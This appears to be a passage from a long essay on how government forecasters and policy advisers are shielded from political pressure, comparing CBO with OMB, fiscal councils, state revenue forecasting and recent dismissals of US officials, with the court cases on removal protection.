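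Recent forecasts show a similar gap. In September 2025 CBO expected growth of 1.8 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, according to CRFB's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028* (2025). *CBO, CEA-OMB-Treasury, and SPF GDP Forecasts* (2025), from the economics blog Econbrowser, found that the administration's forecast was well above both CBO's and the median private forecast in the later years. But CBO is not always in the middle. Early in 2026 it was more pessimistic than other forecasters, as the title of the American Action Forum's *CBO Offers More Pessimistic View of Economy Than Other Forecasters* indicates. CRFB's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* reports that growth and revenue have so far fallen well short of what the president's economists projected under the 2025 tax law.

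### Divided government and the gap between OMB and CBO

Two agencies' estimates of the same president's budget can be compared with each other, even if neither can be checked against the outcome. OMB publishes its estimate when the president sends the budget to Congress, and CBO publishes its own about a month later. In *Serving Competing Principals*, Engstrom and Kernell (1999) collected these pairs of estimates for the 22 years from 1978 to 1999.

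They reasoned that if both agencies were neutral, the gap between their forecasts should not depend on who held power. If OMB worked for the president and CBO for the majority in Congress, the gap should widen when the president and the majority came from different parties. They measured the gap in 1992 dollars, regardless of which agency's forecast was higher, and allowed for the size of the economy.

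When one party held the presidency and the other controlled both chambers of Congress, the gap was about $20 billion wider for spending estimates and about $24 billion wider for deficit estimates than when one party controlled all three. When each party controlled one chamber, the increases were only about $9 billion and $8 billion, and could easily have been due to chance. Revenue estimates showed no partisan pattern, perhaps because the Treasury publishes its own and an odd figure would stand out.

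Engstrom and Kernell also found no partisan pattern in the agencies' baselines. One former CBO director told researchers that for a baseline "the cake is already in the oven". Proposals leave analysts more room for judgment, and politicians care more about them.

The $20 billion figure is uncertain, as its 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the article's standard error, runs from almost nothing to about $40 billion. Only five or six of the 22 years had unified government (the article counts 1995 as both unified and divided), so the comparison depends heavily on three years under Jimmy Carter and the first two under Bill Clinton. The model explains less than a tenth of the variation in the gap.

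Engstrom and Kernell conclude only that "one or both agencies" produced partisan estimates, because they cannot tell from the size of the gap between the estimates which agency skewed its numbers. There are some grounds for suspecting OMB. It was usually the more optimistic agency, and its former director David Stockman later boasted of fudging the numbers to help Reagan bargain with Congress.

The smaller gap under a split Congress points to CBO instead. A president who faces one hostile chamber still has reason to want optimistic figures, so if OMB alone were responsible, the gap should have been about as wide as when both chambers were hostile. Engstrom and Kernell suggest that CBO may have been freer from political pressure when it had two opposed principals, as the advice model also predicts. But the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two kinds of divided government differed,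 and the second-largest gap, $62 billion in 1982, came under a split Congress.

It is also possible that neither agency changed how it makes its estimates. A president who faces a hostile Congress might fill his budget with speculative savings that he doesn't expect to have to deliver, and honest analysts will disagree more about speculative savings than about ordinary ones. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare estimates of similar proposals made under unified and divided government.

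### Two forecasters under the same president

Executive agencies differ in how optimistic their forecasts are, which suggests that answering to a president is not enough to make forecasters optimistic. *Explaining Bureaucratic Optimism* (Krause and Corder, 2007) compared forecasts from two executive agencies, OMB and the Social Security Administration, which runs the public pension system. The forecasts covered 1979 to 2003 at six horizons. OMB's long-term forecasts were more optimistic, and the difference between the agencies grew with the forecast horizon.

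Their explanation is about reputation. An optimistic forecast pleases politicians now and embarrasses the agency only later, when it proves wrong. Agencies therefore care less about mistakes that will take years to emerge, and unstable agencies care least, because the people in charge may be gone by then. In a 2005 article, *Institutional Design versus Reputational Effects on Bureaucratic Performance*, George Krause and James Douglas had examined the related idea that an agency's formal independence should matter less if its staff already fear looking incompetent.

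In an invented example, an agency gains 10 points of goodwill today from an optimistic forecast and loses 20 points of reputation when the outcome is known. A stable agency values each point 10 per cent less for every year of delay, and an unstable agency 30 per cent less.

| Years until the outcome | Cost to the stable agency today | Cost to the unstable agency today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 14.0 |
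| 2 | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 9.6 | 1.6 |

The unstable agency is honest about next year but prefers the rosy forecast from the second year on, when the loss from it drops below 10. The stable agency stays honest until the seventh year. The agencies don't differ in their morals or in how demanding their presidents are. This fits the pattern at OMB, where, according to the career official mentioned earlier, most of the political appointees between the career staff and the president left within two years.

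Optimism that grows with the forecast horizon is weak evidence of political bias on its own. In CBO's table, Blue Chip's private forecasters, who did not work for a president, had almost no bias on growth at two years and overestimated it slightly at five. The widening gap between the two agencies is better evidence, because both faced the same uncertainty.

A comparison of two agencies cannot separate the effect of stability from the effects of their other differences. OMB's forecast supports the president's budget, so he benefits immediately if it is optimistic. The Social Security forecast is used to judge whether the pension system can cover its costs over decades, and actuaries may have a stronger tradition of caution. Krause and Corder show that an agency can work inside the executive branch without being as optimistic as OMB, but not that OMB would become more cautious if its officials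 stayed longer.

### Does a rival improve the forecasts?

Congress created CBO partly to give the president's budget office, OMB, a competitor. An agency should work harder to avoid mistakes if a rival can expose them. Krause and Douglas (2006), in *Does agency competition improve the quality of policy analysis*, tested this with the two agencies' fiscal projections. They found that OMB's projections often became worse after CBO was established, and that CBO's own work did not raise the quality of fiscal analysis.

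They also found that the agencies shared both public and private information, which made their projections similar in quality. Sharing saves effort but makes the two estimates less independent than they look. If OMB and CBO use the same misleading early tax receipts, both will be wrong, and neither will notice the error by reading the other's report.

The test has two weaknesses. First, changes in oil prices and productivity in the decades after 1975 misled every forecaster, so OMB might have become even less accurate without a rival. Second, Krause and Douglas studied projections for the fiscal year already under way, when much of the outcome was already determined. Competition might improve five-year forecasts more, since administrations have been most optimistic in those.

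A competing estimate can be useful even if it doesn't make anyone's forecasts more accurate. If Foster's agency had released his estimate of the Medicare bill in 2003, Congress could have compared it with CBO's. Members would have seen from the $139 billion difference that the cost was very uncertain, even if neither estimate was good.

### Other countries and fiscal councils

American administrations are not unusually optimistic in their forecasts. The economist Jeffrey Frankel studied official forecasts of growth and budget balances in 33 countries and found that they were too optimistic on average. His paper *Bias in Government Forecasts* attributes excessive deficits partly to these forecasts, along with voters' opposition to cuts and politicians' unwillingness to mention them. A chart of his results by Veronique de Rugy of the Mercatus Center shows that the errors grow with the length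 of the forecast. The bias was also larger in booms, when a government that expects the boom to continue sees no reason to save.

Europe's experience suggests that budget rules cannot replace honest forecasts. Under the Stability and Growth Pact, euro area countries are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. In *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, Frankel and Schreger found that every year until the crisis of 2010, most governments that had broken the limit forecast that they would soon be back under it. They conclude that the rule made the bias worse. A finance minister could satisfy the rule on paper by predicting more growth, which is much easier than raising taxes.

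*Government Forecasts of Budget Balances Under Asymmetric Loss* reaches a different result. It covers 15 European governments and finds that, under a fiscal rule, they behaved as though it was worse to be too optimistic about the budget than too pessimistic. The studies may disagree because they cover different countries and years, or because the details of the rules differ. A rule that penalizes forecasts of large deficits encourages optimism, while one that penalizes a government for missing its own forecast encourages caution.

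The same study found that governments' loss functions were more asymmetric at longer forecast horizons and before parliamentary elections, but that a government's ideology made no difference. This suggests that optimism did not come mainly from left-wing faith in public spending or right-wing faith in tax cuts. The result fits the American pattern, in which economists serving presidents of both parties have been more optimistic than CBO.

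Fiscal councils are supposed to remove this temptation by producing the forecast themselves, or at least by checking the government's. Merola (2014), in *Fiscal Forecast Errors*, asks whether governments or independent agencies make better forecasts. Comparing their errors would not be enough to answer that, because councils do different jobs. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility has made the official forecasts since 2010, so its own errors can be examined. A council that only reviews the finance ministry's forecast has no such record, and its effect would have to show up in the ministry's errors. Such a council may be doing its job well even if it never objects, because the ministry may be more careful when it expects a review.

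### Selection and the contrast between Congress and the president

Administrations have forecast higher growth than CBO over long horizons. Krol's study and CBO's own reviews both found this, though they used different methods, so this part of the contrast between legislative and executive advice is well supported. The theories also predict bias in long-range executive forecasts, because the president gains most from a rosy forecast when nobody can check it for years.

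Whether analysts work for a president or a legislature does not by itself determine how good their forecasts are. CBO's advantage in accuracy is small, and its interest rate forecasts were more biased than the administration's. The Social Security Administration was less optimistic than OMB, although both are in the executive branch. Engstrom and Kernell's results do not rule out that CBO sometimes leaned towards the majority in Congress.

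Even the difference in growth forecasts may not result from where the two offices sit in government. Politicians choose which offices to make independent, for reasons that also affect the forecasts. In 1974 many members of Congress, especially Democrats, had lost confidence in the objectivity of Nixon's OMB, so they wanted an office unlike it. They gave CBO a duty to be impartial and barred it from endorsing policies. Economists then had a reason to apply there if they wanted to do impartial analysis, and to go elsewhere if they wanted to help a president. If Congress moved OMB's present staff to CBO, their forecasts might take years to change, or might not change at all.

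Comparisons between countries have the same difficulty, which can make a fiscal council look more or less effective than it is. A government that already values honest forecasts may be more willing to create a council, so its forecasts would look better than its neighbours' even if the council did nothing. Another government may create one only after a fiscal crisis has exposed how poor its forecasts were. Its errors would probably shrink afterwards anyway, because crises are rare, and the council would get the credit. But if researchers compared that country with calmer ones, its council might seem ineffective because it had started with a harder job.

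A better test would compare a country's official forecasts with private forecasts for the same years, both before and after a council took over the forecasting. If the official forecasts moved closer to the private ones only after the change, and official forecasts in similar countries without a council did not, independence would be a more convincing explanation. Researchers would still need to know whether the government had replaced its forecasters or changed its methods at the same time. American states offer more variety than the federal government because they differ in who appoints their revenue forecasters and who can overrule them.

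## Appointment, dismissal and budgets as means of pressure

Who appoints a forecaster matters because politicians can influence a forecast without ordering a change. Such orders are risky, because the analyst may refuse or tell a reporter. Politicians can instead choose a head who already agrees with them, hint that the head's job is at risk, or threaten the office's funds. Often they don't need to do anything, because the analysts can guess what would annoy the politicians.

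### Pressure without an order

A sympathetic head is hard to object to because she may sincerely believe everything she publishes. Engstrom and Kernell assume that presidents and congressional leaders pick budget advisers who share their fiscal aims, and turn to more direct methods only if that fails. The head decides whom to hire, which model to use and which drafts need further review. Replacing an economist who thinks tax cuts raise growth slightly with one who thinks they raise it a lot will change the estimates, even if both are honest.

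The threat of dismissal can sway heads of advisory bodies who disagree with the government. In a hypothetical example, a director's best estimate of growth is 2.0 per cent, but she could defend 2.3 per cent, which the president would prefer. She thinks she has a 10 per cent chance of being dismissed if she publishes the lower figure and a 2 per cent chance if she publishes the higher one. If she rates the harm of losing her job at 50 points, publishing the higher figure reduces her expected harm by 4 points. She will publish it if she rates the harm of shading her estimate at less than 4 points, even though she had a 90 per cent chance of keeping her job with the honest figure. A government that rarely dismisses forecasters may therefore still be putting them under heavy pressure, and if they all give way, there will be hardly any dismissals.

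If a law cut this director's risk from publishing the lower figure to 4 per cent, she would gain only 1 point by shading. A fixed term has a similar effect until it is about to expire, when the politicians who decide on reappointment can again put pressure on her. Engstrom and Kernell repeat a rumour that one CBO director resigned after the chair of the Senate Budget Committee indicated that the director would not be reappointed.

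A threat to cut an advisory office's budget puts pressure on its staff as well as its head. After Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by withholding its funding, the heads of other congressional support agencies knew the same could happen to them. But the threat is less credible when politicians need the office's work to pass laws.

Pressure can also make an office that wants to look independent slower to correct a poor forecast, because the correction would look like giving in.

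### How Congress appoints and removes CBO's director

The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, by custom the majority party's longest-serving senator, jointly appoint CBO's director, and the U.S. president has no role. The chairs of the two budget committees first send them recommendations by letter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office*. Under *2 U.S.C. § 601* (2023), the Speaker and president pro tempore must choose the director "without regard to political affiliation and solely on the basis of his fitness".

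The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, who appoint the director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), both belong to the majority party in their chamber. When one party controls both chambers, the minority has no formal say in the choice, whereas the board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had equal numbers from each party. Each party has a veto over CBO's director only when control of Congress is split. Balanced appointments therefore can't explain CBO's neutrality.

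The director's term is four years. Budget Counsel's *BPLA* lists the early terms as expiring on 3 January of 1983, 1987, 1991 and 1995. Each date fell two months after a midterm election, on the day a new Congress began. A director therefore stays in office through a presidential election, but the party that has just won Congress chooses whether to keep him. On the same schedule, the current term ends on 3 January 2027. A director whose term has expired may remain until Congress appoints a successor.

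Either chamber can remove the director by passing a resolution with a bare majority, and the law does not require it to give a reason. Neither chamber has ever done so. The director's protection against Congress is political, since the majority would have to vote in public and then defend the dismissal. He is much better protected against the president, who has no legal power to dismiss him.

The director also appoints CBO's staff and must do so without regard to party. Members of Congress therefore cannot place their own aides in the office, as senators on OTA's board had done at that agency.

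### Gingrich's threat in 1998

In 1998 the federal budget was moving into surplus for the first time in almost thirty years. Many House Republicans wanted tax cuts, and a larger projected surplus would have made room for them. In June Speaker Newt Gingrich and other leaders wrote to James Walsh, the Republican in charge of CBO's funding. They complained that CBO's estimates had been "consistently wrong - and wrong by a country mile", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Spare the Forecaster*. If CBO did not address the problem, they wanted Congress to review CBO's "structure and funding" in that year's spending bills.

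June O'Neill, CBO's director, told reporters that the letter surprised her. According to Government Executive's *House GOP leaders blast budget projections* (1998), she had met Gingrich the week before, and he had just spoken with CBO's outside panel of economists. "Of course it worries me," she said. "We serve Congress." John Spratt, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, called the letter an "outrageous threat".

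Gingrich had some grounds for complaint. The Christian Science Monitor, which defended CBO, conceded that the agency had overestimated recent deficits and underestimated that year's surplus. The White House budget office had made the same mistakes, while private analysts had done better. Congress, which pays for CBO's forecasts, was entitled to ask why they kept missing in the same direction. But Gingrich was also asking for the change that would help his party's tax plans, and he tied CBO's funding to it.

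CBO did raise its projections that year. O'Neill wrote to Congress that the 1999 surplus was likely to be $20 billion to $30 billion larger than CBO had projected in March. She added that current data did not consistently indicate any long-term improvement in the economy. In August CBO projected a 1998 surplus of $63 billion, up from $8 billion in March.

Tax receipts were coming in faster than expected, so the higher figure was not necessarily a concession. The eventual surplus was about $69 billion, and if O'Neill's staff had inflated the estimate to please Gingrich, it would probably have exceeded that. This comparison is a weak test, because by August the fiscal year had only two months left. The staff had more room to be generous in the longer projections, but a recession, tax cuts and wars upset those after 2000, so the outcome can't show whether the threat affected them.

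Congress left CBO's structure alone. O'Neill departed in January 1999, when her term expired, and Gingrich left Congress the same month.

Democrats were attacking CBO in 1998 too. Tom Daschle, their Senate leader, complained that it looked more and more like "an arm of the Republican Policy Committee". Criticism from both parties doesn't prove that the office was neutral, since one of the complaints could have been right. Republicans had tried to get partisan help from O'Neill. Engstrom and Kernell cite an account of an earlier hearing at which John Kasich, the chair of the House Budget Committee, wanted her to say that President Clinton's budget rested on overly optimistic economic assumptions. Such an answer could have helped Republicans without any change to CBO's projections.

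### The commissioner of labor statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the Labor Department, measures employment, wages and prices. On 1 August 2025 it reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. The same day, President Trump ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He claimed, without offering evidence, that the figures were rigged to make him and other Republicans look bad.

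Revisions are routine, because many employers answer the bureau's survey late. These were unusually large, which was a fair reason to ask about the bureau's methods but not a sign of fraud. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the dismissal groundless and warned that it set a dangerous precedent. He and other defenders of the bureau explained that career staff compile the figures and the commissioner sees them only when they are finished.

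Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, replied that Trump wanted his own people there to make the numbers more transparent and reliable. Moe's concept of responsive competence would justify a president choosing his own people as policy advisers, but that choice is harder to justify for an official whose figures voters use to judge the president's record.

The law offered McEntarfer no help. A commissioner serves for four years "unless sooner removed", and the president needs no particular cause.

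Trump then nominated E. J. Antoni, a Heritage Foundation economist who had often criticised the bureau. Economists of differing politics objected, and the White House withdrew the nomination in September. The Senate confirmation requirement did not protect the commissioner from dismissal, but it made a partisan replacement harder to install.

The dismissal had no obvious effect on the figures in the short run. In September 2025, under an acting commissioner from the career staff, the bureau reported a gain of just 22,000 jobs in August and revised June's figure to a loss. This one report shows that the staff had not started hiding weak numbers, but not how a future commissioner will decide whether to change a method or start an unwelcome new series.

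### The Register of Copyrights

The Register of Copyrights runs the US Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, and advises Congress on copyright law. On 9 May 2025 the office released a report on whether developers may train generative AI models on copyrighted works without permission. The report concluded that some training would count as fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that some commercial training on huge numbers of works would not, particularly if the developer obtained the works illegally and the model's output competed with them.

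The next day the White House told the register, Shira Perlmutter, by email that it was ending her employment. It gave no reason. Representative Joe Morelle, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the Library, said the timing was no coincidence and that she had refused to endorse Elon Musk's plans to train AI on copyrighted works.

The timing fits Morelle's account, but Trump had dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, on 8 May, before the report came out. A White House spokeswoman said Hayden had pursued diversity policies and put books unsuitable for children in the library. Perlmutter may have lost her job because of her report, or because the White House wanted control of the whole Library.

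The central question in Perlmutter's lawsuit is who had the power to dismiss her. The Librarian appoints the register, and after dismissing Hayden, Trump named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian. Perlmutter argues that Blanche's appointment was invalid, so he could not fire her (Howe, 2025, *Supreme Court defers decision*). The administration argues that the register "wields executive power" in regulating copyright, despite the office's ties to Congress (Broadband Breakfast, *Supreme Court Won't Immediately Let Trump Fire Copyright Office Head*).

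A trial judge twice refused to reinstate Shira Perlmutter, the copyright chief, while the case went on. In September 2025 an appeals court reversed that result by two votes to one, according to Publishers Weekly's *On Appeal, Copyright Chief Shira Perlmutter Keeps Her Job* (2025). The majority was troubled by the president's apparent interference with an official's advice to Congress.

On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to let the administration remove Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, while the litigation continued. The Court warned that this was "not a ruling on the merits", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026). In September the trial judge paused his part of the case because Congress was considering a bill that would let the president appoint the office's leader, according to Moreno's *Copyright Chief Firing Fight Paused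 Over Pending Legislation* (2026). Perlmutter was still in office on 1 October, when the administration was again asking the appeals court for permission to remove her, according to Lidgett's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* (2026).

The Register of Copyrights is in a weaker position than CBO's director because her office not only advises Congress but also registers copyrights and makes regulations that private parties must follow. Without those regulatory duties, the administration would have much less reason to call her an executive official.

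### What removal protection survives

For ninety years, Congress relied on a case called *Humphrey's Executor* when it created agencies whose leaders the president could dismiss only for cause, usually neglect of duty, inefficiency or misconduct. The Supreme Court overruled that case by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse her of any of the faults listed in the law.

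Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that because the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf. The commission issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court, and Roberts treated all three as executive power.

Writing for the Court, Roberts accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, and that a body exercising "no part of the executive power" need not be under presidential control. He cited an older case that distinguished the power to sue from powers of "an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress. CBO fits that description because it cannot order anyone to do anything.

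The Court also held, in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), that Congress could not give executive duties to an official whom it had the power to remove. Under the two rulings, Congress can insulate an expert body from the president if the body only provides information, but if the body also has power over private companies, the president will probably be able to dismiss its leaders.

The hardest case is an office that only measures or advises but sits inside an executive department. Congress could try to protect the commissioner of labor statistics from dismissal, arguing that publishing a jobs figure doesn't execute a law against anyone. A president could reply that the commissioner is a subordinate in one of his departments. The Court declined to define the limits of executive power, so neither side can be sure of winning.

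The Federal Reserve remains an exception. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court upheld removal protection for the Fed's governors in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". That tradition goes back to the first national banks, so a new expert body could not easily claim it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented in *Slaughter*, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

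Congress can still make interference more difficult in other ways. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum before a commission acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. On a board with members from both parties, a supermajority rule would give the minority a veto. However, a president could silence an advisory board that needs a quorum by dismissing members and leaving their seats empty, and a minority that can block any decision can also suppress a finding.

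Publication rules may be more useful. The Service notes that the Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general procedural rules for agencies. Congress could probably still require an executive office to release its data on a fixed date and publish its methods. A president could then dismiss the head of the office but could not legally block the release.

### Rules on career staff

McEntarfer's career colleagues had protections that she lacked. The government can normally dismiss established career employees only for cause, after notice and a chance to respond, and they can appeal to an outside board. These protections matter because a new head who wants different numbers usually has to get them from the existing staff.

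Those protections have become narrower. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revived a plan from the end of his first term to create a category for career jobs that influence policy. The government's personnel office issued the final rule in February 2026. Employees whose jobs are moved into the category lose the usual procedures and the outside appeal, so their agencies can dismiss them much more easily. The personnel office estimated that the category would cover about 50,000 jobs, or 2 per cent of the federal workforce.

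Supporters argue that managers must be able to remove poor performers and officials who obstruct an elected president's policies. The rule forbids dismissals for patronage or political discrimination. Critics reply that this ban is hard to enforce without an outside appeal, and that analysts who fear dismissal will be less candid. The effect on expert advice depends on which jobs the president puts in the category. An economist who drafts policy options is more likely to be included than one who runs a survey, though both may produce findings the president dislikes. The rule does not cover CBO's staff, who work for Congress.

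*Trump v. Slaughter* may eventually affect career staff as well. The Court did not decide whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials appointed by department heads. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court's reasoning could also affect civil service protections.

Evidence from the states suggests that a mix of political appointment and merit selection may work best. In a 2006 study of revenue forecasts by state governors' budget agencies, the political scientists George Krause, David Lewis and James Douglas found that agencies forecast more accurately when one method was used for the head and the other for the staff than when both were politically appointed or both were selected on merit. An appointed head may know what the governor needs, while career staff know how the tax system behaves. The old Bureau of the Budget had this kind of mix, with a political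 director leading a career staff.

### State forecasters and their political masters

In some American states the governor's budget agency makes the official revenue forecast, and in others a committee of legislators does. Many states use an independent commission, usually made up of party appointees and outside economists who make separate forecasts and then agree on one. Forty-nine states have some kind of balanced-budget requirement, so an optimistic forecast lets politicians cut taxes or spend more now, but may force painful corrections within months. Thirty-eight states overestimated their revenue for 2009 and had to make more than $31 billion in midyear budget changes.

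Krause, Lewis and Douglas (2012), in *Politics Can Limit Policy Opportunism in Fiscal Institutions*, compared official forecasts from 1987 to 2008. Independent commissions made more cautious forecasts than legislatures, as supporters of insulation would expect. But the most cautious forecasts came from the agencies of governors who could keep running for re-election. Where governors faced term limits, their agencies' forecasts were no more cautious than those of legislatures.

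Voters blame a governor for a budget crisis more readily than they blame any one legislator, so a governor who expects to be in office during a shortfall wants his forecasters to be careful. Krause and colleagues give the example of James Rhodes, who became governor of Ohio in 1975 after promising not to raise taxes. His critics accused him of using overly optimistic forecasts to keep the promise. Within four months of the start of fiscal year 1982, his office had to admit that it expected a $1 billion deficit, and the legislature cut spending and raised taxes. Voters elected a Democrat to succeed him in 1982. Rhodes could not have run again, so the example also shows how a term limit keeps voters from punishing a governor for a bad forecast.

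Legislatures' forecasts were more cautious when different parties controlled the two chambers. This supports the idea behind Bimber's theory, that opposed principals restrain each other. Krause and colleagues conclude that moving the forecast to an executive agency or a commission may help only when there isn't already a political check.

The study measures how cautious forecasts are, not whether they are neutral or accurate. A governor may want a low forecast to resist the legislature's spending plans or announce a surplus before an election. The study also did not test a state version of the Congressional Budget Office, because the legislative forecasts typically came from committees of elected members, such as Arizona's, which has eight from each chamber. States also chose their own arrangements, so the comparison has the same selection problem as comparisons between countries.

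Presidents are limited to two terms, and the federal government can borrow when revenue falls short, so a president is less likely than a long-serving governor to suffer for overly optimistic forecasts. That may help explain why OMB's long-range forecasts are so optimistic when some governors' forecasts are cautious.

### Independent agencies and federal grants

Formal independence may not stop politicians from getting what they want. *Agency Structure and the Distribution of Federal Spending* (Anderson and Potoski, 2016) studied grants and other awards from 68 federal agencies between 1983 and 2002. Some had features meant to insulate them from politicians, such as a board at the top or limits on who could lead them.

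Earlier research had found that federal money tends to go to the districts of politicians who are powerful or face a difficult election. If independence insulates an agency from political pressure, these politicians should gain less from it than from an agency under close control. Anderson and Potoski found no perceptible difference in how responsive the two kinds of agency were to demands from Congress and the president.

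Anderson and Potoski also found that independent agencies' awards varied more than those of controlled agencies. For example, a controlled agency and an independent one might each make an average of ten awards to safe districts and twelve to closely contested ones, which would make them equally responsive to electoral pressure. But if the controlled agency's awards to individual safe districts ranged from nine to eleven, and the independent agency's from five to fifteen, the independent agency's decisions would be harder to predict from politics.

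The variation could mean that experts chose better projects, or that they favoured their pet causes. Anderson and Potoski's method was designed to measure discretion without distinguishing between these explanations, so their results cannot show whether independence improved the decisions.

The findings apply only loosely to advisers. An agency can give a senator's state an extra grant without saying anything false, whereas a forecaster can do a favour only by distorting an estimate that other economists will examine. Professional standards may therefore protect forecasts better than grants. But every agency in the study needed money from Congress, whatever its formal structure, and its officials could anticipate what powerful members wanted, so protecting those officials from removal would not have freed them from this pressure.

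Krause and colleagues cite research finding that independent central banks keep inflation lower, but also note conflicting results on whether insulation from political pressure changes policy in general.

### The accountability objection

People who distrust insulated experts ask who can correct those experts' mistakes. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, Chief Justice Roberts argued that voters should know whom to blame and whom to fire when officials use power badly. He also rejected the idea that independent agencies are free of politics, writing that they are insulated only from the president and may become more obedient to Congress. For support, he quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who later joined the Court and dissented in this case.

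The 1998 threat to CBO supports Roberts's point, because an office beyond the president's reach still faced pressure from the Speaker. Electricity regulation offers another argument for democratic control. Krause and colleagues cite a study that found lower prices in states with elected utility regulators than in states with appointed ones. Voters could judge the elected regulators on that one subject, although low prices do not prove that regulation is good if they leave too little money for maintenance.

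The objection is strongest for officials who make decisions, as Slaughter did. An adviser who only informs leaves the decision, and the blame, with the politician. A president can reject CBO's forecast and explain why, and voters can hold him responsible for the result. They cannot do that properly if he also controls the figures they use to judge him. When Trump dismissed McEntarfer over a weak jobs report, he punished the head of an office that gives the public evidence about his performance.

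Advisers should still be removable, because analysts make value judgments and some are incompetent. A forecaster who misses in the same direction for ten years should have to explain why, and may deserve to lose the job. Politicians can demand an explanation without rewarding a convenient answer if they ask outside economists to review several years of forecasts, publish the review, and only then decide whether to keep the director. Gingrich could consult CBO's own panel of economists in 1998, but he threatened the office's funding in the same week that he spoke to them.

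## What advisers may say, and who believes them

Advisers with secure jobs still work under rules about which questions they answer, whether they make recommendations and who sees the results. One piece of CBO work from 2021 shows how much these rules can matter.

President Biden's Build Back Better Act, a large bill on social programmes and climate change, would have given the Internal Revenue Service more money to audit companies and wealthy people. CBO expected the extra audits to raise more than $100 billion over ten years. But during the debate it announced that it would not count this money as a saving in its estimate of the bill's cost, according to The American Prospect (2023). If the bill became law, CBO would include the money in its projections of the federal budget.

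### A cost estimate, from request to release

CBO has little choice about which bills to examine. The 1974 act, reproduced in Budget Counsel's *Congressional Budget Act of 1974*, requires an estimate, "to the extent practicable", for nearly every bill that a full committee approves. A chair who expects an unfavorable estimate therefore can't block it once the committee has approved the bill. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), committees and party leaders can also request estimates at other stages. A committee's chair and its senior minority member can each request a longer report, whereas at OTA the minority had to go through the chair.

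CBO's analysts take the bill as written and ignore what its sponsors say they intend. If the wording is unclear, they consult the committee's staff, but CBO tells Congress that the analysts draw their own conclusions. They have less freedom to decide what counts as a cost. As CBO explains in its guide to cost estimates, those rules come from budget laws, the House and Senate, and guidelines that the two budget committees, OMB and CBO developed together.

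Under one guideline, a bill's official cost estimate leaves out revenue from extra spending on tax enforcement. This stops sponsors from paying for a new benefit with a vague promise of better administration. In 2021, the guideline also excluded revenue that CBO thought likely. CBO can describe such effects alongside the official estimate, so a careful reader could add the revenue back.

Much of CBO's work happens before the public sees a bill. Committee staff send CBO several versions and receive preliminary estimates, which CBO keeps confidential until the proposal is public. Suppose a committee wants a bill that costs less than $500 billion, and CBO estimates its first two drafts at $620 billion and $560 billion. The committee trims the benefits and publishes a third draft, estimated at $495 billion. Nobody has misled the public, because the published figure describes the bill that Congress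 will vote on. This differs from a president releasing only the one favourable report out of four, when all four assess the same aircraft.

But a committee can also use this process to exploit the rules. A benefit that costs $100 billion a year adds $1 trillion to a ten-year estimate, but only $500 billion if the bill makes it expire after five years, even if everybody expects Congress to renew it. National Taxpayers Union's *Further Improving CBO's Cost Estimate Reports* says that CBO's baseline is often inaccurate for this reason, and blames constraints that Congress placed on the agency.

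Once an estimate is final, CBO sends it to the bill's sponsor, the chair and senior minority member of the relevant committee, and the budget committees, then posts it online soon afterwards. Someone who requests a longer report gets a copy 24 hours before publication. Even if a requester expects unfavorable findings and withdraws the request, CBO publishes the report if the work is nearly complete or would still be useful to Congress. No such rule required the publication of Richard Foster's estimates in 2003.

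CBO never recommends a policy, on the grounds that policy choices involve value judgments that it "does not and should not make". Every two years it publishes a volume of options for reducing the deficit, with an estimate for each.

Outsiders can check some of CBO's work. The agency explains the basis of each estimate, reviews its past errors and posts the computer code for some of its models. For others, such as its long-run model of economic growth, it provides only an overview. In a guide to uncertainty, CBO (2025) lists six common reasons an estimate may be wrong, including vague legislative language and the difficulty of predicting how people will respond. News reports usually leave out these reasons and give a single number.

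### Britain and Germany

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the government's official economic and budget forecasts. Two other bodies more closely resemble the former US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) has advised the German parliament since 1990, and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) writes short briefings for both houses of the British Parliament.

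| Office | Who chooses the questions | Recommendations | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | Committees and party leaders, with a legal duty to cover most bills | None | All final estimates and reports |
| OBR | The law and the chancellor | None | All official forecasts |
| TAB | Members from every party group, usually by consensus | Options only | After a committee accepts the report |
| POST | Its own staff, with advice from a board | None | All briefings |

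The OBR has the narrowest mandate of the four. By law, it must examine the government's policies and may not consider what alternative policies would do. Government departments estimate the cost of each new measure, and the OBR decides whether to endorse their figures. In 2013 the Labour opposition asked to have the OBR check the cost of its election promises, but the government refused. The ban keeps the OBR out of election campaigns, but it also means that voters get an official check only on the government's plans. In the United States, the minority party in Congress can ask CBO for its own analysis.

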